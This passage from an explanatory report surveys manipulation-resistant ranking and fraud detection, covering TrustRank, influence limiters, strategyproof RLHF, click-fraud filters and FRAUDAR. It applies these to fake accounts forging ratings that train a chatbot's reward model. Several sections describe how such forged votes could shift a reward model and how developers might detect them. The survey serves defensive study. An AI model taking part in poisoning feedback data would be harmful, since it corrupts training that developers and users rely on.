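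Tang notes that B's owner can still hurt C by dropping B's link to it, which lowers C's score to 1, level with B's. Maximum flow therefore stops owners from raising their own page's score, but not from improving its rank. Ranking pages by the shortest chain of links from A prevents both, but it ignores most of the evidence, because a page two steps from A ranks the same whether one chain or a hundred lead to it.

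Using the scores as voting weights leaves another gap. Each of B's thousand fakes can also have a maximum flow of 1, because the calculation treats them one at a time. If each fake votes with a weight of 1, the attacker has a thousand votes again. Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, therefore route votes through the trust network together, so that they share the pipes' limited capacity. This limits bogus votes to about the number of trust links from honest users to the attacker.

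All such methods need a starting point that the attacker does not control. Maximum flow starts from the person asking, while TrustRank, a variant of PageRank, starts from pages that people have checked. These methods also need honest members to be reluctant to trust strangers. The usual assumption behind defences that follow links between users is that honest members are well connected to one another and have few links to the fakes (*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026). Attacks at the edge of the network, where honest members have few connections, can defeat some of these methods.

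In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated how much money this kind of defence is worth. They studied 66 million payments, totalling $6.1 million, that AI agents made for online services. They found that three simple ratings of sellers could be forged for little more than transaction fees. One counts a seller's customers, another counts customers who share a supplier with the buyer, and the third adds up what those customers spent. In each case, the forger can create fake customers who pay the forger's own business, so the money comes back to the forger.

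The researchers' alternative traces payments outward from sellers the buyer already uses. To influence it, fake customers must spend real money at those sellers, and the forger does not get it back. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the best-performing version cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for the rating that counts customers in common. That version's top-ranked seller was also the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when sellers were ranked by counting customers.

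The strict maximum-flow version gives a stronger guarantee, but it often can't distinguish between good sellers, because several may reach the same upper limit. All versions assume that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. The work comes from Circle, which has a commercial interest in the market because it issues the digital currency used for most of these payments.

### When every account counts the same

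A reward model that learns from users' ratings and weights every account equally has the kind of symmetry that makes link scores vulnerable. If two accounts swapped all their ratings, the training data would be the same. One person with 400 accounts therefore has as much influence as 400 people with one account each.

Suppose 50,000 people see two answers side by side, and 2% of them, or 1,000 people, say which they prefer. Answer A wins by 700 to 300. A forger with 400 accounts can turn this into a tie by voting for answer B. If a reward model were trained only on these votes, the gap between its scores for the two answers would fall from 0.85 to zero. The 400 accounts equal less than 1% of the people who saw the answers, but they are enough to cancel A's lead because so few people voted. As with a link farm, the defence depends on how much a fake costs. Here, the price of an account that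 can vote depends on whether the developer requires a phone number, a payment or a history of ordinary use.

A better way of counting votes would not remove the problem. The forger could open 1,000 accounts and make them vote exactly as the 1,000 honest users did, but with A and B swapped. Any rule that treats all accounts alike and has no built-in preference for either answer must then produce a tie, because no one can tell from the votes which thousand accounts belong to real people. This argument applies the idea behind Cheng and Friedman's proof to votes.

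Their theorem does not apply directly, because it is about members of a network who rate one another and want to raise their own rank. Chatbot users have no rank to raise, and they rate answers instead of one another, so fake accounts cannot form loops that multiply their influence. In a plain count, each fake account adds one vote, whereas a single fake page doubled B's PageRank.

A reward model also learns from sources other than the votes, including the large body of text used to train its underlying language model and the ratings of many other answers. If forged votes contradict these sources, their effect may be partly reduced. But the reward model may also learn to favour whatever the promoted answers have in common and apply that preference elsewhere, and weighting votes equally doesn't guarantee either outcome.

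*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises an earlier result by the computer scientist John Douceur, that Sybil attacks are practically impossible to prevent unless a central authority vouches for identities. A chatbot company, unlike a search engine, can be that authority. It issues the accounts and may hold payment details and years of usage records, so it doesn't have to treat all accounts alike. The simplest way to treat them differently is to give new accounts less weight, although honest newcomers then lose influence too.

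Most chatbot users have never said whether they trust one another, so a flow-based method has no network to use. Christiano (2016) observed in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about who is malicious. The stakes are not low for a model with millions of users, so it is important to have some raters whose honesty the developer has checked.

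## Trusted sources and limits on each rater's influence

TrustRank, a variant of PageRank that Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen introduced in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), removes the small score that PageRank gives every page automatically. Trust starts only at a few sites that a person has checked, and spreads from there through links. Experts can usually recognise blatant spam, but they are far too slow to check the whole web. TrustRank extends their judgements by relying on what the researchers called approximate isolation, the pattern that good pages seldom link to bad ones because people who make useful pages have little reason to.

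### How trust spreads from the seeds

The first step is to choose which pages an expert should review. The best candidates are pages whose links lead to many others, because trust can spread furthest from them. To find them, Gyöngyi and his colleagues reversed every link on the web and ran PageRank on the result. Under this inverse PageRank, a page scores well if it links to many pages that in turn link to many more. An expert then reviews the pages in order of score, and those that pass become the seed set.

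In the second step, a computer calculates each page's trust score t:

t(p) = c × Σ t(q)/outlinks(q) + (1 − c) × d(p)

Here d(p) is 1 divided by the number of good seeds if p is one of them, and zero otherwise. The only change from ordinary PageRank is that the random surfer's jumps always land on a seed.

Trust fades with distance from a seed, since a page four links away is more likely to be spam than a page one link away. Each link therefore passes on only the fraction c, again 0.85, of the trust it carries. A page also divides its trust among its links, because people who put hundreds of links on a page tend to choose them less carefully.

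The 2004 paper gives an example web of seven pages, of which pages 1 to 4 are good and 5 to 7 are spam. Inverse PageRank selects pages 2, 4 and 5 for an expert to check. The expert rejects page 5, so pages 2 and 4 become the seeds and end up with the highest scores, 0.18 and 0.15. But page 4's owner has been tricked into linking to page 5. Because that is page 4's only link, page 5 gets 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, which is more than the 0.12 of page 3, a good page. Page 1 is also good but scores zero because no page links to it. Page 5 gets a high score even though the expert identified it as spam, because failing the check only stops a page from becoming a seed.

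### The test on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. The sites with the highest inverse PageRank included a lot of spam, because spammers had copied a large public web directory, including its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped any that the major directories did not list, which left about 7,900. One researcher then inspected the first 1,250 by hand and accepted 178. Accepted sites had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable organization, such as a university, government office or company, so that they would probably stay reliable.

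To evaluate TrustRank, they sorted all sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The top group had only 86 sites, and the bottom one had 5 million. They inspected 50 random sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. They then ranked all the sites by TrustRank and divided them into 20 groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups.

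Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group and about 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. The top five TrustRank groups had virtually none. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank group down by seven groups on average and left good sites mostly where they were.

Further down the ranking, TrustRank was much less useful. If a search engine had accepted only the sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 14% of the sampled sites it accepted would still have been spam, compared with 18% of the whole sample, and it would have rejected 45% of the good ones. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero, whether good or bad. The researcher who judged the sample had also helped to design the method, though he had first learned from search company experts how they identify spam.

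TrustRank did less well in a later comparison. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) tested several methods on a public collection of British web pages, with each method set to catch 80% of the spam. Only 30% of the pages TrustRank flagged were spam, compared with 87% for Fercoq's own method, which also learns from known spam pages and can ignore suspicious links. So a low trust score is weak evidence that a page is spam, even if a high score is good evidence that it is not.

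### Why a farm without trusted links scores zero

A link farm gets its score from the random jumps that land on its pages. Under TrustRank no jumps land there, so if no chain of links leads from a seed to the farm, all its pages score zero, however many there are.

If the owner of a good page has been tricked into linking to the farm, some trust does get in, but adding pages to the farm does not increase it. Suppose the good page has trust s and n links, one of which goes to the farm's target, and the target exchanges links with k farm pages. The target's score is then

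t = c × s/n + c² × t = 3.1 × s/n

and k has disappeared. A farm of a thousand pages does no better than a single partner page. Under ordinary PageRank, the thousand pages alone were enough to give the target about 460 times the average score.

Ruderman's student paper *A comparison of two trust metrics* (2004) proves that if the surfer never jumps to a spam page, the total score of all spam pages is at most c/(1 − c), or 5.7, times the score that the tricked pages had before the attack. This holds because every walk that ends on a spam page must first pass through a tricked page, and the attacker cannot make walks reach the first tricked page more often. Ruderman adds that the cost of tricking a page should rise roughly in line with its score, because popular sites guard themselves better and charge more for links. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure prices.

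Some of the TrustRank researchers later proposed a companion measure called spam mass, which is the part of a page's ordinary PageRank that comes from jumps landing outside the trusted pages. The farm's target has 460 times the average score and no trusted links, so all of its PageRank is spam mass. If a popular honest site had the same PageRank but got 400 of the 460 from trusted pages, its spam mass would be only 13% of the total.

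The comparison needs a correction because no list contains every good page. If the list includes only one in every hundred good pages, the trusted part comes out roughly a hundred times too small, and nearly the whole web looks like spam. The search engine therefore has to scale up the trusted part, using an estimate of how much of the web is good.

Spam mass is a better test than TrustRank for obscure pages. A little-known legitimate page and a spam page may both have almost no trust, but only the spam page is likely to have a high PageRank as well. Spam mass can still mislabel a large, legitimate community as spam if the trusted list leaves it out, because its members' links to one another give them a high PageRank that doesn't come from trusted pages.

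### Tricked pages, missing topics and the choice of seeds

Spammers trick the owners of good pages into linking to them, and they also buy expired domains that directories still list. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison used 20,005 sites from a Swiss web directory as seeds and found that 95 of them were on a search company's list of known spam.

People can be careless even when vouching for a person. Advogato, a website for open-source developers, let members certify one another and calculated trust outward from a seed. Someone opened an account in the name of Richard Stallman, a leader of the free software movement, and 288 members certified the impostor as a "Master". One of them was fairly sure the account was fake but wanted to honour the real Stallman. The impostor could then have certified other fakes.

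Advogato also limited how much trust each member could pass on, with higher limits for members closer to the seed. Ruderman found a way for an attacker to raise those limits. In one example, the attacker tricks one member near the seed, whose limit is 400, and 400 distant members, whose limits are 1 each. These limits should let in at most 399 fake accounts. But the member near the seed has certified one of the attacker's accounts, which can then certify the 400 distant members. This brings them close enough to the seed to have limits of 25, so the maximum rises to 9,999. Ruderman's limit for PageRank avoids this problem because it depends on the tricked pages' scores before the attack.

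Thin coverage is harder to fix than trickery. Wu and colleagues also ran TrustRank on 65 million pages, with about 194,000 seeds from a public directory. About 80% of the pages received no trust, and topics with many seeds dominated the top of the ranking. A spam page that fooled someone in a well-represented field such as sport could therefore outrank good pages about image processing.

To fix this, they calculated a separate trust score for each topic and added the scores up, so that a topic with few seeds counts as much as one with many. They tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites by counting how many known spam sites remained in the top ten of 20 groups.

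| Ranking method | Known spam sites in the top ten groups |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| One trust score per topic | 42 |
| The same, with finer topics and better seeds | 33 |

Splitting the seeds at random instead of by topic left 55 on average, so most of the improvement came from the topics themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that spam in small communities now ranks higher.

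Language raises the same difficulty. In the AltaVista test, the researchers could not judge 43 of the 1,000 sampled sites, most of them East Asian, because the sites had no English translation. Reviewers also need to be able to judge a site before they can choose it as a seed.

Whoever picks the seeds has a great deal of power. Each of the 178 seeds receives at least 0.15/178 of all trust, even if no other site links to it. On a web of 31 million sites, that is about 26,000 times an equal share. Requiring each seed to belong to an identifiable institution made the seeds more durable, but it also meant that trust started with universities, governments and companies and reached everyone else only through their links.

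Christiano describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once. Groups with incompatible preferences can use the same system because each user decides separately whom to deal with. But if a reward model produces one score for everybody, its developer has to decide whose judgement counts.

### Earning influence by predicting well

A recommender system can let raters earn influence, so no one has to choose trusted people in advance. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the influence limiter, their 2007 algorithm for sites that recommend books, films or articles based on other people's ratings. People were already selling votes on the news site Digg at the time.

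The recommender predicts whether a particular user, the target, will like an item. Each time someone rates the item, the prediction changes, and the system records by how much. If the target later rates the item, the system can work out whether each earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate. Raters gain credit for reducing the error and lose credit for increasing it.

The limiter then shrinks a rater's effect on the next item so that the possible harm never exceeds the rater's credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n. (This c is unrelated to the c in PageRank.) An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most n × c/n = c of net damage, even if the accounts coordinate. An account that builds up credit by rating honestly for months and then starts to lie can do no more harm than the good it has already done, plus the allowance. The guarantee holds regardless of how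 many raters are honest.

This protection also makes the system largely ignore honest newcomers at first. Suppose errors range from 0 to 1, c is 1, n is 1,000, and the system scales down a rating in proportion to the rater's credit when that credit is below 1. A newcomer starts with a credit of 0.001. If each rating at full strength would reduce the error by 0.1, credit grows by 10% per rating, and the newcomer needs 73 ratings to reach full influence. Protection against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would raise this to 145. The wait grows with the logarithm of n/c because credit compounds.

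Resnick and Sami proved that the total information the limiter discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that no other algorithm with the same protection can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. It takes many ratings to tell an informed person from a lucky guesser, and until then a system that limits the guesser must also limit the informed person. If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, log(n/c) has no upper limit, and a safe recommender must ignore every rater.

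The guarantee covers total error, which may not be what an attacker cares about. A company might rate hundreds of unrelated items honestly, then use all the credit it earned to promote its own product. The recommender would be no less accurate overall, but the promotion would still succeed. *PORE*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues, likewise aims its guarantee at untargeted attacks, which lower the quality of recommendations in general. The influence limiter also measures only the immediate effect of a rating. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could rate one item to distort later predictions, and that this is easier in a recommender than in a financial market because the recommender's formula is often public.

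### When raters misreport their preferences

Real people with one account each can also distort a reward model if they care how the policy trained on it behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies raters who answer dishonestly to get a policy they prefer. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by answering dishonestly, whatever the other raters do.

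In an example adapted from their proof, one rater values only accuracy and the other only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The system chooses the answer with the higher average satisfaction, which is A, with 0.5 against 0.375 for B. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like accuracy, A appears to give them 0 instead of 0.5. A's average then falls to 0.25, and the system chooses B. The first rater's actual satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

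Having more raters does not necessarily help. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, under a recent method designed to maximise average satisfaction, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case bring that average close to zero when nearly the maximum was possible. In their construction, the dishonest rater disagrees strongly with all the others and claims to care intensely about a quality that matters to nobody. The exaggeration decides the outcome because no other rater expresses an opposing preference about that quality.

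A completely strategyproof method can also perform very badly. With k raters and no further assumptions, its worst-case result is at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 10% for ten raters, however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule gives terrible results if everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does if both options are bad.

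Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie. It first estimates, from each rater's comparisons, how much weight that rater gives to each quality of an answer. It then takes the median weight for each quality instead of the average. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the average jumps from 0.52 to 20.3, but the median stays at 0.5. That rater could move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.5, which would lower the median when the rater wants it higher.

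Estimates from limited data are uncertain, so the method computes a range of plausible weights for each rater. It then finds the lowest value each possible policy could have within those ranges and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. With d qualities and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n). The constant depends partly on how well the comparisons cover everything a policy might do, because a lie could steer the policy almost anywhere.

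The shortfall from the best possible policy has two parts. One is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as raters are added. The other is proportional to k × √(d/n), so it grows with the number of raters unless each rater judges more comparisons. With four times as many raters, each would have to judge 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. A small team of paid raters might manage this, but chatbot feedback comes from millions of users who give one or two ratings each, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

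The theory also makes three strong assumptions. A rater's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known qualities, the policy must be able to adjust each quality independently, and the median must settle near the average as raters are added. The two-answer example breaks the second assumption, because neither answer combines B's accuracy with A's warmth. The third fails if 60% of people give warmth a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, since the average is 0.4 but the median is 0. Using the median to stop a determined minority from exaggerating can therefore also mean ignoring a minority that sincerely cares about warmth.

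The median is also vulnerable to fake accounts. If 100 fakes join 900 honest raters and all claim an extreme weight, the median moves from the middle of the honest group to about its 56th percentile. That shift is modest, but once fakes outnumber honest raters, the forger can choose the result.

### What could serve as a seed set for user feedback

A chatbot developer could build a seed set from paid raters, or from long-standing customers whose past ratings have proved reliable when checked. But TrustRank needs links to pass trust from these people to others, and chatbot users do not vouch for one another. The developer could use agreement instead, giving some trust to strangers who rate answers much as the trusted raters do.

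Agreement with trusted raters is a poor replacement for links from trusted sites because a rater can produce it without anyone's cooperation. A link farm needs somebody on a trusted site to link to it, and Ruderman's limit holds because such links are hard to get. Someone faking feedback can make a thousand accounts look reliable by using them to ask a chatbot easy questions and approve the good answers.

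Agreement with trusted raters is not enough to show that another rater can be trusted. Honest raters often disagree with one another, as those for InstructGPT did, so a forger who matches the trusted raters on 19 answers out of 20 and lies about the twentieth would look more reliable than an honest rater. Users who want something different from what the trusted raters want would also lose influence, even if they answer honestly.

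The influence limiter would keep raters from earning much credit on easy questions. If the reward model already predicts that people will like an answer, one more approval hardly changes the prediction and earns almost no credit. To use the limiter, the developer would need to have trusted raters judge a random sample of the answers that users have rated. The sample would have to stay secret, because a forger who knew which answers were in it could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

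Few users rate often enough to reach full influence. If trusted raters check 1% of rated answers, a user who needs 73 checked ratings must give about 7,300 in total. The developer could instead pool users into groups, such as everyone who has paid for a year, and let each group earn credit as if it were one rater. Groups would earn influence much faster, but a forger could get a share of it by paying to join, and the forger's false ratings would reduce the whole group's credit.

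Trust can spread more easily between answers than between people. When a reward model learns that a careful rater liked one answer, it also raises the scores of similar answers, even without links between them. Trusted judgements are therefore useful as direct training data. Meta kept annotators' judgements as its main reward when it added user reactions. As with TrustRank, the main weakness is limited coverage, since raters who read only English give the model little guidance about medical advice in Polish.

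A developer could also adapt the comparison behind spam mass by training one reward model on all the feedback and another on trusted judgements alone. After putting their scores on a common scale, the developer would look for answers that the first model scores far higher than the second. Some of those answers would score highly because of forged approval. Others would be popular with honest users whom the trusted raters do not represent, so a person would have to review the answers before the developer discarded any feedback.

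## Click fraud and how it is detected

Search engines that charge advertisers for clicks have to decide which clicks to discard. In 2002 Google began letting advertisers bid for ad space beside the results for a chosen search and pay only when someone clicked. An accounting firm, for example, might offer up to $10 a click to appear when people search for "tax return". A year later Google began placing ads on other people's websites and paying the sites' publishers for the clicks.

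### Who gains from a false click

Dishonest publishers click the ads on their own pages, hire low-paid workers or run automated programs to do it, or arrange their pages so that visitors click by accident. Advertisers may click a competitor's ads to use up its budget. People also click the ads on a rival publisher's site to make the rival look guilty of fraud and get it penalized.

The search engine has a conflict of interest because it earns money from every false click it fails to catch. Wilbur and Zhu (2009), in *Click Fraud*, concluded that fraud lowers the search engine's revenue when many advertisers compete for a keyword, because they cut their budgets to limit the risk. When competition is weak, fraud can move money from the winning advertiser to the search engine. Wilbur and Zhu recommended that a neutral third party audit the detection systems.

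### Why intent is hard to detect

The two sides in *Lane's Gifts v. Google*, an Arkansas class action, agreed to settle for $90 million and to let an outside expert examine Google's methods, according to KDnuggets' *Tuzhilin Report on Google Click Fraud is available* (2006). The expert, New York University information systems professor Alexander Tuzhilin, visited Google three times and interviewed more than a dozen employees.

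The central difficulty in Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* is that a click's validity depends on the person's intent. Someone may click on an ad, leave, and click again soon after to check a detail. The advertiser pays twice, and no log records whether the second click reflected real interest.

Even simple cases require an arbitrary cut-off. Someone who clicks twice ten seconds apart may be comparing prices. If the clicks are a quarter of a second apart, the person probably double-clicked out of habit, and the second click can't make a purchase more likely. The limit has to fall somewhere in between, but there is no obvious reason to choose half a second over one second. Google charged for both clicks of a double-click until March 2005, and dropping the second charge noticeably reduced its revenue. Tuzhilin could not see why Google had taken so long to make the change.

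Companies therefore define invalid clicks by the procedure that finds them. Experts can write rules, such as not charging for a second click within a second of the first. Analysts can look for unusual behaviour, such as one person clicking an ad 100 times a week when four is normal. A company can also train a classifier on past clicks known to be valid or invalid. Google relied mainly on the first two methods. Tuzhilin thought Google could also build a classifier for its filters. Its engineers disagreed with him about whether this was feasible, because the classifier would need a balanced set of clicks whose validity was known.

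If a company publishes its procedure for detecting click fraud, cheats can stay just within the limits, but if it keeps the procedure secret, advertisers can't check their bills. Google kept its procedure secret and reported the daily number of invalid clicks without saying which clicks they were.

### Four layers of checks

Google first removed its employees' test clicks and unreadable records. Several automatic filters then checked the other clicks soon after they happened, mostly with simple rules. Slower programs looked for more complicated patterns over longer periods, alerted staff, and warned or expelled publishers. A team of about two dozen people investigated suspicious cases and complaints by hand.

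The slower programs could use stricter thresholds because an alert only led to an investigation, whereas a filter cancelled the charge. In one attack, loosely coordinated clicks on an advertiser's ads came from many internet addresses. The filters missed them, but an alert picked them up. When Google expelled a publisher, it refunded advertisers for every click on that publisher's site over a certain period, including the genuine ones.

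Refunds made it reasonable to improve the filters after an attack had succeeded. Tuzhilin noted that this approach would be unacceptable where the damage is irreversible, as with computer viruses or terrorism.

Google could not say how often its filters were wrong, because it did not know which clicks were truly invalid. The evidence it offered was indirect. Earlier filters had already caught 97–98% of the clicks that one new filter flagged as invalid. Advertisers had complained far more often since late 2004, but the number of refunds had hardly changed. One would expect this if the system caught nearly everything, but also if the filters and the investigators all overlooked the same attacks.

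Tuzhilin judged Google's efforts "reasonable" but wrote that the evidence was not conclusive enough to satisfy him as a scientist. He also dismissed the fraud rates in the business press as guesses. Any estimate of invalid traffic that relies on a detection system omits whatever the system fails to detect.

*Measuring, fingerprinting and catching click-spam in ad networks* developed a way for advertisers to estimate false clicks for themselves. Using data from ten ad networks, it identified seven ongoing attacks that the major networks were not catching. It also imitated twenty kinds of known attack and found that no network stopped all of them. The tests showed that outsiders could work out some of the networks' secret rules.

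### Accounts that act in step

One false approval may look like a real one, but a forger usually needs many. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) used that need to find false likes of Facebook Pages. Each user can like a Page only once, so raising its count takes many accounts. Because Facebook had made accounts hard to steal or fake, forgers tended to reuse the few they controlled.

CopyCatch searches for at least n users who all liked the same m Pages, with the likes for each Page falling within a short period, though the periods for different Pages can be far apart. The method doesn't require anyone to know whether a particular like is genuine. Facebook was using it by 2013.

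Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, leave out the timing and look only at who approved what. Their method gives any group of accounts and products the score

g = (total weight of the reviews by these accounts of these products) / (number of accounts + number of products)

A review of a product with d reviews has a weight of 1/ln(d + 5). Reviews of popular products count for less because many honest people review the same bestseller.

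Suppose 50 accounts have all reviewed the same ten products, which have no other reviews. The group scores 2.08. If each account had reviewed only one product, with five reviews per product, the group would score 0.36.

There are too many possible groups to score them all. FRAUDAR starts with every account and product and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least to the total weight, until nothing is left. It then returns the highest-scoring group from any step.

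Hooi and colleagues proved that this group's score is at least half the highest possible. In the best group, every member must contribute at least the group's score, because otherwise removing that member would raise the score. When the program first removes one of these members, every other account or product still present contributes at least as much. Each review connects an account to a product, so adding up all the contributions counts each review twice, which is why the guarantee is only half.

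Forgers often try to look normal by also reviewing popular, legitimate products. This doesn't lower the group's score, because reviews of products outside the group don't count and the weights depend only on how many reviews each product has. If the weights depended on how active each account was, forgers could make their false reviews count less toward the score by adding harmless ones.

The guarantee also limits how much a hidden group can have done. If the best group found has a score of D, then a accounts can have given b products at most

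2 × (a + b) × D × log(a/λ + 5)

false reviews, where λ is the smallest share of any of these products' reviews that is false. The limit follows because no group can score more than 2D, and no product in the group can have more than a/λ reviews, which sets a minimum weight for each false one.

For example, suppose D and λ are both 0.5. Fifty accounts could all review the same five products, since their 250 reviews would be within the limit of 256. With six products they would write 300 reviews, which exceeds the limit of 261, so no such group could exist. The limit does not usefully constrain 50 accounts that promote a single product.

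For a set of TripAdvisor reviews, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 fake accounts promoting 100 to 1,000 products could have written less than 2% of the possible reviews without being detected. That is less than one false review per product. (Their formula and the size of the dataset suggest a looser limit, probably two or three per product.)

In a test of FRAUDAR on Amazon reviews, the researchers added 200 fake accounts and 200 promoted products to 2,000 real accounts and 2,000 real products. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that are flagged. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 out of 1 once the average fake account had reviewed eight of the promoted products. This held for fake accounts that also reviewed real products and for hijacked accounts with a real history.

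FRAUDAR also searched 1.47 billion follower links collected from Twitter in 2009 and found 4,031 accounts that followed members of a group of 4,313, with 68% of all possible links present. Reviewers who did not know which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged then checked a sample. They found that 57% of the followers looked fraudulent, no longer existed or were suspended. The figure was 25% for unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers, and 12% for random unflagged accounts. Some of the other 43% of flagged followers may have been well-disguised fakes, but banning the whole group could have punished honest users.

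Forgers can adapt to such methods. Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2015), in *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks*, studied like farms, businesses that sell likes on Facebook. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* reports that some farms spread their likes over longer periods and also like popular pages, as ordinary users do. Facebook's detection methods at the time worked poorly against these farms. The study looked instead at what the accounts posted and found that farm accounts shared other people's content more often than ordinary users did. Spreading out likes may hide a farm, but it also reduces how many likes each account can sell in a month.

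### Making false clicks lower the price

Immorlica, Jain and colleagues (2005), in *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*, tried to make false clicks harmless without having to identify them. They studied an auction like the one Google was believed to use. The search engine estimates each ad's click-through rate, the chance that a person who sees the ad will click on it. It multiplies this rate by the advertiser's bid and shows the ad with the highest result. For each click, the winner pays

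price = p/λ

where λ is now the winner's estimated click-through rate and p is the runner-up's bid multiplied by the runner-up's rate. If the estimate is right, the winner pays an average of p each time the ad appears.

A false click costs the winner money immediately, but it also raises the ad's estimated click rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. Whether these effects cancel out depends on how the search engine estimates the rate. In the simplest method that makes them cancel out, the price of a click is p multiplied by the number of times the ad has appeared since the previous click.

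Suppose p is one cent and an ad appears 100 times between two real clicks, so the second click costs $1. A false click on the 40th appearance would cost 40 cents and the next real click 60 cents, so the total would still be $1. If a script loads the page another 1,000 times and clicks every time, each click costs one cent and the advertiser loses $10, compared with $1,000 at a fixed price of $1 a click.

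Immorlica and colleagues proved a similar result for a class of methods that estimate from how often an ad appears between clicks. Over a long enough period, false clicks hardly change the average payment per appearance, even if the attacker knows in advance when every real click will come.

Other sensible methods do not have this protection. Suppose the search engine estimates the click-through rate as the share of the ad's last 1,000 appearances that led to a click. An attacker can click heavily for 1,000 appearances, stop for the next 1,000, and repeat. Many of the false clicks then come while the estimate is still low and the price per click is high, and the attacker has stopped by the time the price falls. If the real click-through rate is 1% and a tenth of the appearances are false, the paper's formula implies that the attack raises the average payment by about 47%.

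The result applies to a single advertising space and a period in which the same advertiser keeps winning. In practice, false clicks also raise the ad's estimated click-through rate and could help it win, so advertisers might click on their own ads.

Nobody pays for a thumbs-up on a chatbot's response, so a false one can't make later ones cheaper for a victim, as a false click can. The closest equivalent is the influence limiter, which takes credit from raters when their ratings make predictions worse.

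### Clicks in Google's search ranking

Clicks on ordinary search results cost site owners nothing, but they may raise a page's rank. Google's representatives repeatedly denied that clicks were a significant ranking factor. According to Hobo Web, a search marketing site, Google analysts such as Gary Illyes called clicks a "very noisy signal" and warned about manipulation.

The US government's antitrust case against Google produced evidence that clicks matter a great deal in search. *Search Engine Roundtable's New Court Docs* quotes a ruling that Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of user data. According to the ruling, user data includes which links people click, how long they hover over a link, and how quickly they return from a page, and it is critical at every stage of the search process. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) has also required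 Google to share some user data with competitors.

Both accounts can be partly right, because signals that are noisy individually can be informative in large numbers. If Google treats a quick return to the results page as a sign of dissatisfaction, someone faking clicks also has to imitate a satisfied visit.

Search Engine World's *Does Buying Clicks Actually Improve Google Rankings?* describes "click providers", businesses that promise to have real people search for chosen words and then click on the customer's site. A filter for automated clicks would not catch these clicks. There is little public evidence about how well such services work against Navboost, or how many of their clicks Google discards.

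Google's 13-month click record should make brief click fraud campaigns less effective, at least for popular searches. Suppose a page gets 1,000 clicks a month from one search and Google gives every month equal weight. Someone would have to buy 13,000 clicks to double the total. For a page that gets ten clicks a month, 130 would be enough. Google has not published its weighting, so these figures are only illustrative.

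### What a chatbot company could use

A chatbot company could search its records for new accounts that do little except rate answers, or for accounts that suddenly change their habits. But these checks work best on accounts that repeat the same behavior many times. Most users rarely rate anything, and a forger with enough accounts can use each one just as rarely.

CopyCatch and FRAUDAR also work only if accounts approve the same items. Thousands of people can like one Facebook Page, but a chatbot usually writes each answer for one user, so two accounts will rarely rate the same text. The company would first have to group similar answers, such as all those that recommend a particular brand of running shoe. Fifty accounts promoting that brand would then share only one target, the case FRAUDAR's limit does not cover. Honest runners who like the shoe would produce the same pattern. The company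 would have a better chance of catching a business that sells false ratings to many customers and reuses its accounts.

Another difference is that Google pays publishers, so it knows who profits from clicks on their sites and can stop paying them. Someone who forges ratings to promote a shoe earns money from selling shoes, so the AI company has no payment to trace or withhold. Advertisers are also billed for clicks, which gives them a reason to study their charges and complain. No one is billed for false ratings, and a user who gets a slightly worse recommendation has no way to connect it to ratings that other people gave months earlier.

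A sincere rating is also harder to confirm than a genuine click. A purchase is strong evidence that the click before it was genuine, and Tuzhilin thought Google should use purchases in its filters. A programming assistant may have similar evidence if the user's code later passes its tests, but most conversations have no comparable outcome.

A refund corrects a false charge, but deleting a false rating does not remove its effect from a model that has already learned from it. The company would have to retrain the model or correct it some other way. Before training, however, the company has more time to check ratings than an advertising filter has to check clicks, which must be classified almost as fast as they arrive. The company can hold ratings back for weeks, look for accounts that act together, and have people investigate the suspicious ones before training the reward model on any of the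 ratings.

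## False votes and ratings aimed at AI models

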